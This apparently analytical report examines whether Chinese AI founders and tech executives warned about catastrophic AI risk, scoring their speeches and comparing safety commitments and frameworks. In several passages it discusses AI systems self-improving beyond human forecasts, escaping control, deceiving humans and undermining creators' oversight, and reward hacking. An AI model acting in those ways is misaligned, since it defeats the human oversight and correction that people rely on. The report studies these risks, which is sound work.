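Yan began his keynote by recalling that he had been one of China's first doctoral students in deep learning, around the time Geoffrey Hinton was working on AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system. Hinton also spoke at the conference's main forum, on whether digital intelligence would replace human intelligence. He compared people developing AI to someone with a pet tiger cub, who must either get rid of it or make sure it never wants to kill them when it grows up. Hinton thought AI was too useful for people to give up, so he wanted countries to work together on training it not to want to take control.

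Yan's answer to monopoly does not address this danger. Sharing the tiger among many owners would not make it any tamer.

Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the other warning. He had briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, on AI that April, and Concordia AI notes that he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced systems. He said AI was beginning to show a capacity for self-improvement, and that once it ran its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that the rush to deploy AI would probably weaken human oversight.

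Speed matters because safety reviews may not keep up. Suppose an AI system takes twelve months to produce its first successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. A three-month safety review fits easily within each of the first two intervals, fills the third, and is longer than the fourth. Shortages of chips or electricity could keep the intervals from shrinking like this, so Zheng's scenario is not inevitable.

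Yan described an early version of the same process as good news. He said that AI now supported or generated over 70 per cent of MiniMax's code and 90 per cent of its data analysis, and that better models helped the company build still better ones. He also said that AI does not share people's natural limits on how fast they can learn. MiniMax's staff were still running the training, so this was far from what Zheng feared. But a year earlier, people had labelled the data that models learned from, and by 2025 models did the basic labelling while people supervised the models' reasoning. This change brings the problem of superalignment closer.

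### What wide access would and would not prevent

Yan did not say in the keynote that wide access would make AGI safe. Other people do say so, and his remarks on monopoly are the closest he came to discussing safety. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. The worst danger of AGI is that a few people will use it to dominate everyone else.
2. They can do this only if nobody else has comparable AI.
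3. Cheap and open models give other people comparable AI.
4. Wide access therefore prevents the worst danger.

This is a serious answer to the risk of concentrated power. A government or company with the only AGI could outplan its rivals and do without the workers and soldiers who might refuse its orders. That would be much harder if many others had similar systems.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because an open model is of limited use to someone who cannot afford to run it. Yan said the cost of running leading models had fallen tenfold in a year and might do so again within a year or two. He also said that a chatbot conversation once used a few thousand tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), while a session with an agent could use millions. If use per task rises a thousandfold and the price per token falls tenfold, each task costs a hundred times as much. The agent's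 work may well be worth that price, but the poorest users might be able to afford only chatbots, while large companies run many agents.

People can also have access to a model without having a say in how it behaves. Yan himself said that differences between models reflect the values of the organisations behind them. Users with the skill and the computers can at least retrain an open model, but users of a closed one mostly have to accept the developer's choices.

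At the same conference, Yu Xiaohui, who heads a research institute under China's industry ministry, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear materials. Wide access may increase this danger, because even if only one person in a million would use such help to kill, giving it to more people makes an attack more likely.

The argument is even weaker on loss of control, because it starts by assuming that people will be in charge. Suppose that each developer has an independent 1 per cent chance of building a system that escapes human control. The chance that at least one of *n* developers does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent for five developers and 39 per cent for fifty. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the overall risk rises with the number of developers whenever their risks are even partly independent.

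A defender of wide access can reply that the other systems would stop the rogue one. Hejuan Zhao (2025), who interviewed Hinton in December 2025, reports that he thought only other advanced AIs could realistically stop a rogue AI. He wanted AI to care about people as a mother cares about her child, and said it would take other "AI mothers" to control a rogue one. His analogy puts people in the weaker position of the child, whereas Wang Xiaochuan's made them the parents. Hinton treated the mother's care as something developers must work out how to build.

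In the example above, the other systems would have to contain the rogue one about seven times in eight for fifty developers to be as safe as five without this defence. Those other systems would also have to be trustworthy. Yan's first reason for expecting variety is weak here, because models with different personalities may come from much the same training methods. If those methods fail to give one model the right goals, they could fail for many models at once.

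People could also give up control without any AI system escaping. DigiChina's *Forum* describes a July 2026 essay in the Party's main theory journal that seems to include preserving human judgement and power in its idea of human control. AI that serves everyone could still erode both if everyone relied on it for decisions.

### Open source "until AGI"

Yan has since committed some of his own wealth to wide access. 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax闫俊杰：不再从公司领取薪酬 直到公司实现AGI* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after a period of market volatility, he told staff he would take no pay until the company achieved AGI. He also set aside personal shares worth 1 per cent of the company for a fund to support open-source communities, and another 4 per cent to reward staff over four years. The short report mentions no money for safety research.

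That November he gave his first podcast interview in English, to an investment manager at Scottish Mortgage, a British fund that had bought shares in MiniMax's listing. *MiniMax创始人闫俊杰：将一直开源直到实现AGI* (杨亮, 2026) reports that Yan said AGI should belong to everyone rather than to any one company, country or organisation. The Chinese business outlet 字母榜 quotes him as saying that MiniMax intended to keep releasing its models openly until AGI was achieved.

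The word "until" is awkward because access would matter most once AGI exists. If MiniMax stopped releasing models then, the most powerful ones would belong to the company rather than to everyone. Yan may only have meant "for as long as it takes", as he apparently did in his promise about pay. A good safety reason to stop at AGI is that no developer can recall an open model after release, but neither report says that Yan gave this reason.

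The decision may not be his alone. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that the leaders of Chinese AI laboratories felt no government pressure to close their models, but it suggested that support for open release might be less durable than they believed.

Yan's remarks on the podcast also complicate his claim that open models are catching up. In December 2025 he had told the same manager that the best Chinese models reached about 95 per cent of the performance of the best American ones at a tenth of the cost. On the podcast he said that the last 5 per cent might be much harder than the first 95, and that computing power was always a constraint. A small lead may hardly matter when someone uses a model to write a report, but it could decide whether a cyberattack gets past a defence.

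Yan hoped that MiniMax might one day have the largest post-training system of any company. In 字母榜's account, his goal was to reach the frontier of intelligence, though such a system would also put MiniMax in a good position to study alignment, because post-training includes alignment training.

On the podcast, he also gave the company's name a commercial meaning, with "Mini" standing for lower running costs and "Max" for greater intelligence. Earlier in 2026 he had told Global Times that the name came from minimax, a rule in game theory (杨沙沙, *MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访*). A player who follows that rule picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who thought AGI could cause extinction and applied the rule would be extremely cautious about building it. But Yan took the name to mean finding the best solution under limited conditions.

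### "A little scared"

The remark that sounds most like a warning came in December 2025, when Yan told the entrepreneur and interviewer Luo Yonghao that successful models leave their makers a little scared. The sentence alone does not make clear what scares them. They might fear what a powerful model could do, or they might equally be nervous about a costly technical gamble that has succeeded, or about how quickly a competitor could do the same.

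Only the first of these is about danger to other people, and even then the score would depend on the harm he had in mind, so the remark scores 0 for now. If Yan did mean the models' power, he said so a few weeks before MiniMax's shares began trading. That would be evidence against the idea that an upcoming listing discourages founders from talking about risk, although investors might have thought a slightly frightening model was likely to be a good one.

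### Jiang's "no fear" and self-evolving agents

Jiang's best-known line on the subject, "We have no fear", comes from a May 2025 interview about StepFun's products and plans (zhangxinyue, 2025, *StepAI Announces Key AI Model Developments*). The line looks like a dismissal of AI risk when quoted without that context. Jiang went on to say that the path to AGI was clearer than ever. He was confident that StepFun could build models combining several kinds of intelligence, including visual and spatial, and that these would lead to AGI.

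He was therefore most likely denying a fear of failure or of stronger competitors. The article names OpenAI and Google as the leaders and discusses how DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, had changed ideas about winning users. The exact wording also deserves little weight, because the English looks like a rough translation. At one point Jiang appears to list "Nezha" and "Black Wukong" as AI products, when they are almost certainly a film and a video game. The line scores 0, and recording it as a dismissal of catastrophe would be unfair.

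Jiang's September 2025 forecast bears more directly on safety. At an investment forum in Shanghai, he predicted that AI agents would work for longer, move from the digital world into the physical one, and progress from learning through experience to "self-evolution". According to gmt8press' *Jiang Daxin, a stepping star, said* (2025), he reasoned that human data is limited and biased, so AI cannot surpass human intelligence by relying on it alone, and agents will instead learn by interacting with their environment. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot made a similar case for moving beyond human data in 2024.

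"Self-evolution" could mean at least three things. An agent might keep notes on what worked while the underlying model stayed the same. Developers might retrain the model on the agent's experience. Or the agent might design and run the training of its own successor. Jiang's explanation fits the first two best. Zheng's warning in July was about the third, in which people no longer decide what the next system learns or when to stop.

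The two men were therefore probably describing different stages of the same process. At the earlier stages people can still inspect the notes, choose the training tasks and reject a bad model. These checks weaken as agents do more of the work, and Jiang's other two predictions make them more important. TMTPost's *StepAI CEO Predicts Three Major Trends for AI Agents’ Future* (2025) says he expected agents to handle longer and more complex tasks without human intervention. An agent that works alone for a week has more time to go wrong before anyone notices, and one that controls a car or a robot can injure people if it goes wrong.

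Jiang was right that human data is biased, but people still have to choose what an agent's environment rewards, so reward hacking is still possible. Neither report of the talk mentions reward hacking or any other danger, so the forecast scores 0.

The clearest warning from StepFun came from co-founder Zhu Yibo rather than Jiang. Zhu signed the Shanghai Consensus, the statement from the July 2025 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. According to Concordia AI, the statement warns that advanced AI systems "may deceive humans and escape our control", and that some current systems already show an ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. The statement also calls on leading developers to give assurances that their systems are safe. Zhu's signature scores at least 3 and came only seven weeks before Jiang's forecast.

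Caixin's *StepFun raises USD717 million outpacing newly listed AI rivals* lists Zhu as chief technology officer in 2026, so he was a senior figure at the company. Jiang very likely knew about the statement. That doesn't show that he agreed with it, but ignorance of the subject is unlikely to explain his silence.

### What silence can and cannot prove

Some of the silence is due to what reporters left out. When Wang compared AGI with nuclear bombs at a conference in June 2024, several English-language reports of the event omitted the comparison. If Yan or Jiang made a similar remark in a long interview about products, reporters could have omitted it too.

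The two men have also missed some of the best opportunities to speak. Neither took part in the Beijing panel where the other founders discussed safety, and neither is among the main speakers that ChinaTalk lists for the AGI-Next summit of January 2026. Yan had an obvious reason to be busy, since MiniMax's shares had started trading in Hong Kong the day before the summit. He is also known for being "low-key", according to Turing Post, and a reserved person may say little about any fear. Being in Shanghai does not explain the missed opportunities, since Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at the city's 2025 conference alone.

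A simple calculation shows how little silence on business occasions proves. Suppose that a founder who worries about loss of control mentions it on 10 per cent of such occasions, and one who doesn't worry mentions it on 2 per cent. An observer who starts out thinking that Yan is as likely to be worried as not, and then hears nothing on five occasions, should still put the chance at about 40 per cent:

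0.5 × 0.9⁵ / (0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.98⁵) ≈ 0.40

Suppose someone asks him directly about extinction, and that a worried founder would acknowledge the danger 80 per cent of the time and an unworried one 20 per cent. A single answer that didn't acknowledge it would lower the chance that he is worried from 50 to 20 per cent, which would make it stronger evidence than all five silences. The calculation for the silences also overstates what they show, because it treats them as independent, and a founder who has decided to leave the subject to others will be silent every time.

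Yan's 2025 keynote is the most informative case. He had time to prepare it, and MiniMax published the transcript. Others at the conference were talking about human control, but he chose to discuss monopoly. His choice is good evidence of what he wanted the public to hear from MiniMax, but weaker evidence of what he believed.

Public silence is even weaker evidence of what a founder advises in private. In early 2026 Premier Li invited Yan to a meeting to comment on the government's work report and its next five-year plan. The headline of the Global Times interview that followed was about worry over a possible AI bubble, which Yan thought mattered less than concentrating on one's own progress. Silence also doesn't show that a company does nothing, since MiniMax has signed voluntary Chinese safety commitments and discussed risks in its share prospectus.

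A worried founder might also keep quiet because speaking seemed pointless. After the 2026 conference, Asia Society judged that proposals framed around loss of control were unlikely to win support, and that cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or weapons had better prospects. A worried founder could have called for that cooperation without sounding alarmist, but the reports of Yan's and Jiang's remarks do not mention misuse either.

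## What the heads of the larger Chinese technology companies said

In May 2023, Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, warned in Beijing about losing control of advanced AI. He raised the subject before any of the five start-ups, but soon stopped talking about it. The earliest comparable statement from the start-ups is the one Zhang Peng signed in March 2024, and Wang Xiaochuan compared AGI with nuclear bombs a year after Li's warning.

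The comparison group is four heads of large companies: Li; Zhang Yong and Eddie Wu of Alibaba; and Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360. It leaves out the leaders of Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei, the computer-vision company SenseTime and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, so it can't show whether they spoke about catastrophe.

### The warning at the Zhongguancun Forum

Li gave his speech, "Large Models are Changing the World", on 26 May 2023 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a Beijing technology conference to which Xi Jinping had sent a congratulatory letter. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, he talked mostly about benefits but also mentioned developments that could harm humanity and called for preventing a loss of control over advanced AI. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public reference to loss of control by the chief executive of a major Chinese technology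 company.

This warning scores 3 on the remark scale. Harm to humanity could mean extinction, which would score 4, but it could also mean something much milder, and Concordia AI paraphrases the warning instead of quoting it.

Li proposed that countries with advanced AI should cooperate on rules, in the spirit of Xi's foreign-policy slogan about a "community of common destiny for humankind". He added that a country had to get to the "cards table" first if it wanted a say. This made the danger of AI a reason for China to build advanced AI quickly. The argument has some force, since countries without the technology may well have little influence over its rules. But if every country reasons this way, they will all speed up development before they agree on any rules.

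Li's warning came about two months before China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button", and five months before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. This suggests that executives don't always wait for officials to talk about control first. Li was more likely responding to the debate abroad, where an open letter that spring had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

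Eight days earlier, Li had told a congress in Tianjin that the greatest danger to humanity was stagnation, not the uncertainty that innovation brings (Ma, 2023, *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC*). The two speeches are compatible, because someone can fear both a lack of progress and progress that escapes control. But they suggest that loss of control was one of several themes for Li rather than a settled concern.

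### Three friends at Nishan

On 26 June 2023, a month after the warning, Li, Zhang and Zhou all spoke about safe AI at the Nishan Dialogue, a government-backed internet forum in Shandong province. According to *AliCloud, Baidu, and 360 Bosses ‘See Eye to Eye’* (Lv and Liu, 2023), Zhou posted a photograph of the three of them and wrote that they saw "eye to eye".

Li asked for legal frameworks, ethical standards and a system that tolerates mistakes and corrects them. China Daily's *Building secure, trusted AI* (2023) reports that he wanted to prioritise risk prevention while leaving room for experiments and "course correction". Correcting mistakes after they happen is a good way to deal with a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but it cannot deal with a loss of control, because by definition people could then no longer correct the AI.

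Li also returned to his gambling metaphor in June. According to *Robin Li* (Li, 2023), he said a seat at the table would give China a stronger digital industry, whereas in May he had said it gave a country a voice in making rules for AI. He said the governance challenge should not be overlooked, and presented Baidu's new model as an improvement in "content safety". The reports of this speech do not mention loss of control.

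Zhang, then Alibaba's chairman, said that safe and reliable AI had become the industry consensus and that better laws were creating a sound environment for development. Zhou wanted models to be secure, reliable and controllable, and to work as people's assistants. China Daily reports that he named data security and untrustworthy content among the weaknesses of existing public models. All three speeches score 1, including Zhou's, because his "controllable" was probably just the official watchword.

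Zhou had a commercial reason to raise security, since 360 sells it. At a conference in December 2024 he listed six areas of opportunity for the coming year. The last was AI security, by which he meant both using AI to solve security problems and making AI itself secure. He also said that AGI would not arrive soon and advised companies to fix bottlenecks in traditional industries instead of chasing "grand narratives" (Sun, 2024, *T-EDGE Conference Panel Calls for Use of AI*). These remarks again score 1.

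### Li's doubts about AGI

Li's later remarks were mostly about putting AI to use. In November 2023 he told a forum in Shenzhen that China needed a million AI applications but not 100 large models, and that repeatedly developing such models was a huge waste, the South China Morning Post reported. In May 2024 he said at the VivaTech conference in Paris that AGI was more than ten years away and that nobody knew how to achieve it. His fear about AI was that it was improving too slowly, according to NBC Bay Area. Both remarks score 0.

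The article he signed for the website of the Party newspaper *People's Daily* in March 2025 is better evidence of what he chose to raise, because no interviewer set the questions. ijiwei, a Chinese technology news site, summarises the risks he named as technology ethics and the difficulty of moving people into new jobs. He answered that AI should assist human development. The article scores 2.

In an interview that November for *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026), Li said he didn't think about AGI much and was not convinced that it existed. In Paris he had used the term to mean a computer as smart as a human, or sometimes smarter, but now he meant a single model "better than anyone at every aspect", which is closer to superintelligence. Someone could share his doubts about such a model and still expect human-level AI soon.

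Li also recalled that American opinion leaders had called AI very dangerous in early 2023 and asked for a six-month delay. "But nothing really happened in China," he said. In the condensed interview that the magazine published, he did not mention that he had issued his own warning that spring.

When Campbell asked whether America's AI race was reckless, Li said he favoured guardrails but wanted regulators to stay half a step behind the technology and watch how it developed. That could work for Baidu's driverless taxis, where regulators can learn from minor accidents before allowing more cars on the road, but it is a poor approach to a system that might escape control the first time it failed. The harm he acknowledged was to near-term employment, so the interview scores 2.

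In May 2026, Li described self-evolution as a defining theme of the AI era in a keynote to Baidu's developers, according to TechNode (2026). Jiang Daxin of StepFun had used the same ambiguous term in 2025.

### Eddie Wu's road to superintelligence

On 24 September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud-computing conference in Hangzhou that AGI now appeared inevitable and was only a beginning. He said AI would then become superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass humans. The speech was at least as ambitious as anything the five founders had said. Wu described three stages, which appear in the full translation in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. Their Chinese names are in Li (2025), *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*.

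| Stage | Hallmark | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence of intelligence (智能涌现) | Learning from humans | Acquires general abilities from digitised human knowledge |
| Autonomous action (自主行动), the present stage | Assisting humans | Breaks down tasks, uses tools and writes code |
| Self-iteration (自我迭代) | Surpassing humans | Learns from raw data about the world and improves its own training |

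The third stage depends on two things, the first of which is direct access to data. Wu pointed out that a car company usually plans next year's model from surveys and meetings, which give AI only second-hand information. He thought an AI with all the underlying data about the vehicle could design a far better car. Two months later, Li said that even someone as clever as Einstein can't solve a problem without knowing that it exists. Both men thought intelligence is of limited use without information about the world, but Li concluded that companies should concentrate on applications, and Wu that they should connect AI to everything.

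The other requirement is self-learning. Wu expected models to build the infrastructure for their own training, optimise their supply of data and upgrade their own design. This goes further than Jiang's agents that learn from experience. Wu did not mention the human approval and assistance that the Beijing red lines require for such self-improvement. He said that AI in the second stage works towards "human-defined goals", but he did not say who would define its goals in the third.

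He also said that every interaction would fine-tune the model. This would make safety testing much harder, because the model in use would soon differ from the version that passed the test. Developers could test it repeatedly, but they would have to do so often enough to keep up with what it learned.

The scale of use would add to the difficulty. Wu said that the number of tokens people use was doubling every two to three months, or growing 16 to 64 times in a year. If human reviewers now checked one in every thousand outputs, and their capacity stayed the same while outputs grew at that rate, a year later they would be checking between one in 16,000 and one in 64,000. AI could help with the checking, but people would then have to trust that AI.

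Wu described the benefits in detail, including medical breakthroughs, sustainable energy and interstellar travel. He said there might one day be more agents and robots than people, and that humanity would press the "accelerator" once AI reached what he called the singularity. In the speech, he proposed nothing like the brakes that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had called for eight months earlier.

Wu's speech scores 0. He came closest to discussing risk when he asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. "We are optimistic about the future," he answered, and described programmers who give one instruction and find a finished system the next morning. In this example the AI makes people more productive, and nobody watches it while it works. Wu also predicted that only five or six cloud platforms in the world would be able to meet the demand for AI, which he presented as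 a business opportunity rather than a danger of concentrated power. He complained that current ways of using models handle privacy poorly, but only in a list of technical shortcomings.

It was also a case for spending money. Alibaba was investing 380 billion yuan in AI infrastructure over three years and expected its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. The editor's introduction to Afra's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* notes that Alibaba's share price jumped, and suggests that the growth of its cloud business and its spending plans best explain the new message. Wu would have wanted to build the same data centres if he sincerely believed in superintelligence, so the investment doesn't show what he believed.

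Six weeks later Wu presented the same three stages at the state-backed World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, but this time he said that superintelligence was still "far in the future". The transcript in zhangxinyue (2025), *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*, opens with government targets for 2035 and spends several paragraphs on the elderly, people with disabilities and other groups that new technology can leave behind. Wu ended by hoping for a future that was "secure" and "inclusive", which scores 1 under the rule for unclear mentions of safety. His forecast seems to have depended partly on whether he was addressing developers and investors or officials.

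### Researchers and other executives

Researchers at these companies worked on subjects that their chiefs rarely mentioned. In July 2023, less than a month after Zhang's speech at Nishan, researchers at Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University published CValues, a test of how well Chinese-language models match human values. It measures "safety" (how little harmful content a model produces) and "responsibility" (whether it gives positive and humane guidance). Concordia AI reports that the researchers tested ChatGPT and nine Chinese models, and that ChatGPT scored highest on safety.

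CValues is alignment research only in a limited sense, because it tests a model's answers, not its goals. Still, some people at Alibaba were evidently thinking about the values of its models. Perhaps their interest didn't reach the chief executive's speeches because researchers write for each other, while a chief executive's words can move the share price.

At the 2024 World Internet Conference, an executive from Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, proposed a traffic-light system with "red lights" against AI applications that violate human values, according to Concordia AI. This proposal would score 2 because it concerns how people use AI. Li Hang of ByteDance had gone further in March by signing the Beijing red lines, which cover the behaviour of AI systems themselves. Neither man headed his company, so the comparison of company heads below excludes them.

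### Why the chiefs hold back

Afra, who writes about Chinese technology, offers two explanations in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (Afra, 2025). The first is that Chinese technologists see technology as a tool for particular jobs, while many people in Silicon Valley see it as a force that develops by its own logic. Chinese technologists talk constantly about AGI but mostly don't believe in it, which Afra calls a "faith gap". People who see technology as a tool don't expect it to take over the world, so they have little reason to warn about loss of control.

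Li's record since late 2023 fits this well, as does Zhou's dislike of grand narratives. Wu is the obvious counterexample, because he said in a speech that superintelligence was coming and described how it would improve itself, yet named no danger. One of CSET's experts appeared in the NBC News article *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), and the research centre's notice of the article describes Wu's speech as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about practical applications. Weak belief in AGI may explain why Li stopped warning about it, but it can't explain Wu's silence about the risks unless he didn't believe his own speech.

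Afra's other explanation is political. In 2020 Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in public, and the authorities then stopped Ant's stock market listing. A campaign against large internet companies followed. Regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion, and the head of the delivery company Meituan drew scrutiny for posting an ancient poem that readers took as criticism of the state. According to Afra, large companies stopped offering grand visions and talked about compliance and stability instead.

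The larger companies had more reason to learn this lesson than Moonshot, Baichuan or StepFun, which did not exist at the time. But the lesson was about criticising the government, and people who warn about AI usually ask the government to do more. Political fear should therefore have discouraged executives from offering grand visions or complaining about regulation more than from calling for control. In 2025 Wu offered a grand vision without a warning, which suggests his silence about danger had some other cause.

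Li's warning is further evidence against the political explanation, since he gave it at a forum that Xi had publicly endorsed. Two months later, according to TIME, the government made Baidu a leader of its task force on standards for large models. If the warning harmed Baidu politically, it did not prevent that appointment.

The heads of state-backed laboratories also speak freely about AI risk. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Zhou Bowen, who once led AI at the online retailer JD.com and now runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. Logogram argues that Chinese experts have considerable freedom to comment on issues where the leadership hasn't settled on a view. Company heads may have less, because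 they could lose customers and investors over a remark that would do a professor little harm.

The need for official permission is a more specific reason for caution. Li told Campbell that an American company may put a driverless car on the road if no rule forbids it, while a Chinese company needs a rule that allows it. He said foundation models often require permission too. An executive who is waiting for approval has good reason not to call the product dangerous. Li's remarks to TIME in 2023 are consistent with this. He welcomed the task force's shift to a "build-than-regulate mindset" and hoped Baidu would soon be able to offer public services in many settings.

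But Li warned about loss of control when Baidu was particularly dependent on officials. The company had unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but would not release it to the public until 31 August. He may have thought the warning was safe to give because it concerned more advanced AI than Ernie, and because international rules would not have delayed a Chinese chatbot. The start-ups also needed official approval for their models, so that need can't by itself explain a difference between the two groups.

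### The two groups compared

The four incumbent chiefs discussed AI on 13 occasions between 2023 and 2025.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | What he raised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Li, Tianjin congress | Danger of stagnation | 0 |
| May 2023 | Li, Zhongguancun Forum | Loss of control | 3 |
| June 2023 | Li, Nishan | Governance, content safety | 1 |
| June 2023 | Zhang Yong, Nishan | Safe and reliable AI | 1 |
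| June 2023 | Zhou, Nishan | Data security, reliable content | 1 |
| 2023 | Li, TIME profile | Growth, lighter regulation | 0 |
| November 2023 | Li, Shenzhen forum | Too many models | 0 |
| May 2024 | Li, VivaTech | Slow progress | 0 |
| December 2024 | Zhou, T-EDGE panel | AI security | 1 |
| March 2025 | Li, signed article | Ethics, jobs | 2 |
| September 2025 | Wu, Hangzhou speech | Benefits of superintelligence | 0 |
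| November 2025 | Wu, Wuzhen speech | Secure and inclusive AI | 1 |
| November 2025 | Li, TIME interview | Jobs | 2 |

A fair comparison excludes signatures and counts each occasion once, at its highest score. By this count, six leaders of the five start-ups (Zhang Peng, Tang Jie, Wang Xiaochuan, Yang Zhilin, Yan Junjie and Jiang Daxin) account for 20 occasions in the same years.

| | Start-up leaders | Incumbent chiefs |
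|---|---|---|
| Occasions | 20 | 13 |
| Named any risk (1 or more) | 9 (45%) | 8 (62%) |
| Named loss of control, alignment or catastrophe (3 or 4) | 4 (20%) | 1 (8%) |
| Scored 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Scored 3 or 4 and clearly volunteered | 1 | 1 |

The heads of the larger companies mentioned risks more often than the start-up leaders did, but usually mild ones, such as unreliable content or lost jobs. Three of their eight mentions come from the Nishan forum, where safe AI was an expected subject. When the start-up leaders did mention a risk, they were more likely to talk about alignment or extinction.

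The start-up leaders' larger share of high scores could easily be due to chance. If the five remarks that score 3 or 4 were spread at random across the 33 occasions, the incumbents would have at most one of them about a third of the time. Two of the start-up leaders' four high scores also come from the June 2024 panel in Beijing, which included no incumbents. Without that panel, the start-up leaders have 2 high scores on 17 occasions, or 12 per cent, close to the incumbents' 8 per cent.

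The start-up leaders were also prompted to discuss the subject more often. Wang and Yang were probably answering a moderator on that panel, and Yang made his other high-scoring remark after an interviewer asked whether AI would destroy civilisation. Tang mentioned superalignment unprompted, but in a slide heading at a conference abroad. Li's speech of May 2023 is therefore the only one of the five high-scoring remarks that a speaker clearly volunteered to a Chinese audience. None of the incumbents' 13 occasions included a direct question about extinction, so it is not known how Li or Wu would have answered one.

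Large companies have more executives who speak in public, and so more chances for one of them to say something alarming. One warning from an incumbent is therefore weak evidence that incumbents in general were worried. But reporters also cover large companies more closely, so a striking remark by the head of Baidu or Alibaba is less likely to go unreported than one by the head of a start-up. This makes a lack of reported warnings stronger evidence that the head of a large company gave none. Li also accounts for 8 of the 13 occasions, so the incumbents' figures mostly reflect what he said.

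Wu is a more useful example than Li for separating the effect of ambition from that of company size, because he led an established company but shared the start-ups' goal. His Hangzhou speech was most like the talk that Yan of MiniMax had given in Shanghai two months earlier about the benefits of AGI, although Yan also asked whether a few companies might monopolise the technology.

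## What the companies signed, disclosed and did about safety

The founders' statements and signed commitments were a poor guide to what their companies did. Zhipu and MiniMax promised in writing to publish a plan for handling severe risks from their models, but neither had done so by December 2025. Moonshot made no such promise, but in October 2026 it deliberately made a new model worse at hacking.

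### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) names sixteen companies, of which Zhipu was the only Chinese one. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, but does not name them. Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan may have declined to sign, or may never have had the chance.

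Signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A framework has to explain:

- the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, with reasons and examples;
- how the company will test whether a model is near a threshold, before release and, where appropriate, during training;
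- which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold;
- what the company will do if a model reaches the threshold anyway. In the extreme case, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

The other commitments depend on the thresholds. If a company says it will not release a model that lets an untrained person shut down a power grid, outsiders can ask whether it tested for that ability and what it found. If a company has named no threshold, outsiders cannot show that it crossed one, so its promise to hold back an intolerably dangerous model means little in practice.

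The commitments apply only to "frontier" models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company some months behind the leaders could argue that its models do not count. This is a weak excuse for publishing nothing, because a framework is most useful if it exists before the company has a dangerous model.

METR, an American non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, counted twenty signatories by December 2025, twelve of which had published frameworks (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The only three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were among the eight that had not, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

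MiniMax signed on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline (MLex, 2025), so at first it had an excuse for not having a published framework. But the chip designer Nvidia signed on the same day and is among the twelve companies with published frameworks.

If nationality had nothing to do with publishing, the chance of all three Chinese signatories being among the eight would be 8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18, or about 5 per cent. Something about being a Chinese company therefore probably mattered. One likely cause is that approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe gave several Western companies a reason to write fuller frameworks, while Chinese start-ups probably felt less of this pressure. Politics may have mattered too. Singer suggests that red lines could look too restrictive when Beijing wants to show that it is embracing AI.

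A published framework does not guarantee good behaviour either. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached a red line. But outsiders could see this because the promises were public.

### What Zhipu told a survey

The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed AI companies for a July 2025 index. Zhipu answered that it had published its safety framework and was putting it into practice. The institute repeated this claim in its comparison of signatories that November. But METR's list contradicts the claim, and the institute's own reviewers concluded in 2026 that Zhipu had no published framework. The reviewers are more credible, since a published document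 should be easy to find. Whoever filled in the survey may have been thinking of a different document.

The survey also asked whether companies had a plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial. Zhipu said that it had an internal plan, which it preferred not to release because its models had not yet reached AGI. But outside researchers can find mistakes in a plan only if they see it, and they should have the chance to do so before anyone needs the plan. OpenAI also said that its plan was internal, but it pointed to a public account of its approach. By December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Zhipu had indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risk. This seems inconsistent with already having a plan in July, unless the two plans cover different things.

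Some of Zhipu's other answers were better than those of its American competitors. It said it had a written policy of telling regulators if tests showed an unacceptable risk, which OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI did not. It also said that it had successfully tested withdrawing a model worldwide within twelve hours, and that it had an emergency plan with a named person in charge. It did not claim to have held a live emergency drill.

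Zhipu also reported training versions of its model on dangerous tasks before release, to see how harmful the model could become. This test is important for a company that releases its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because anyone who downloads them can do the same training. OpenAI and xAI said they had not run such tests, though OpenAI argued that they were unnecessary for models whose weights it keeps private.

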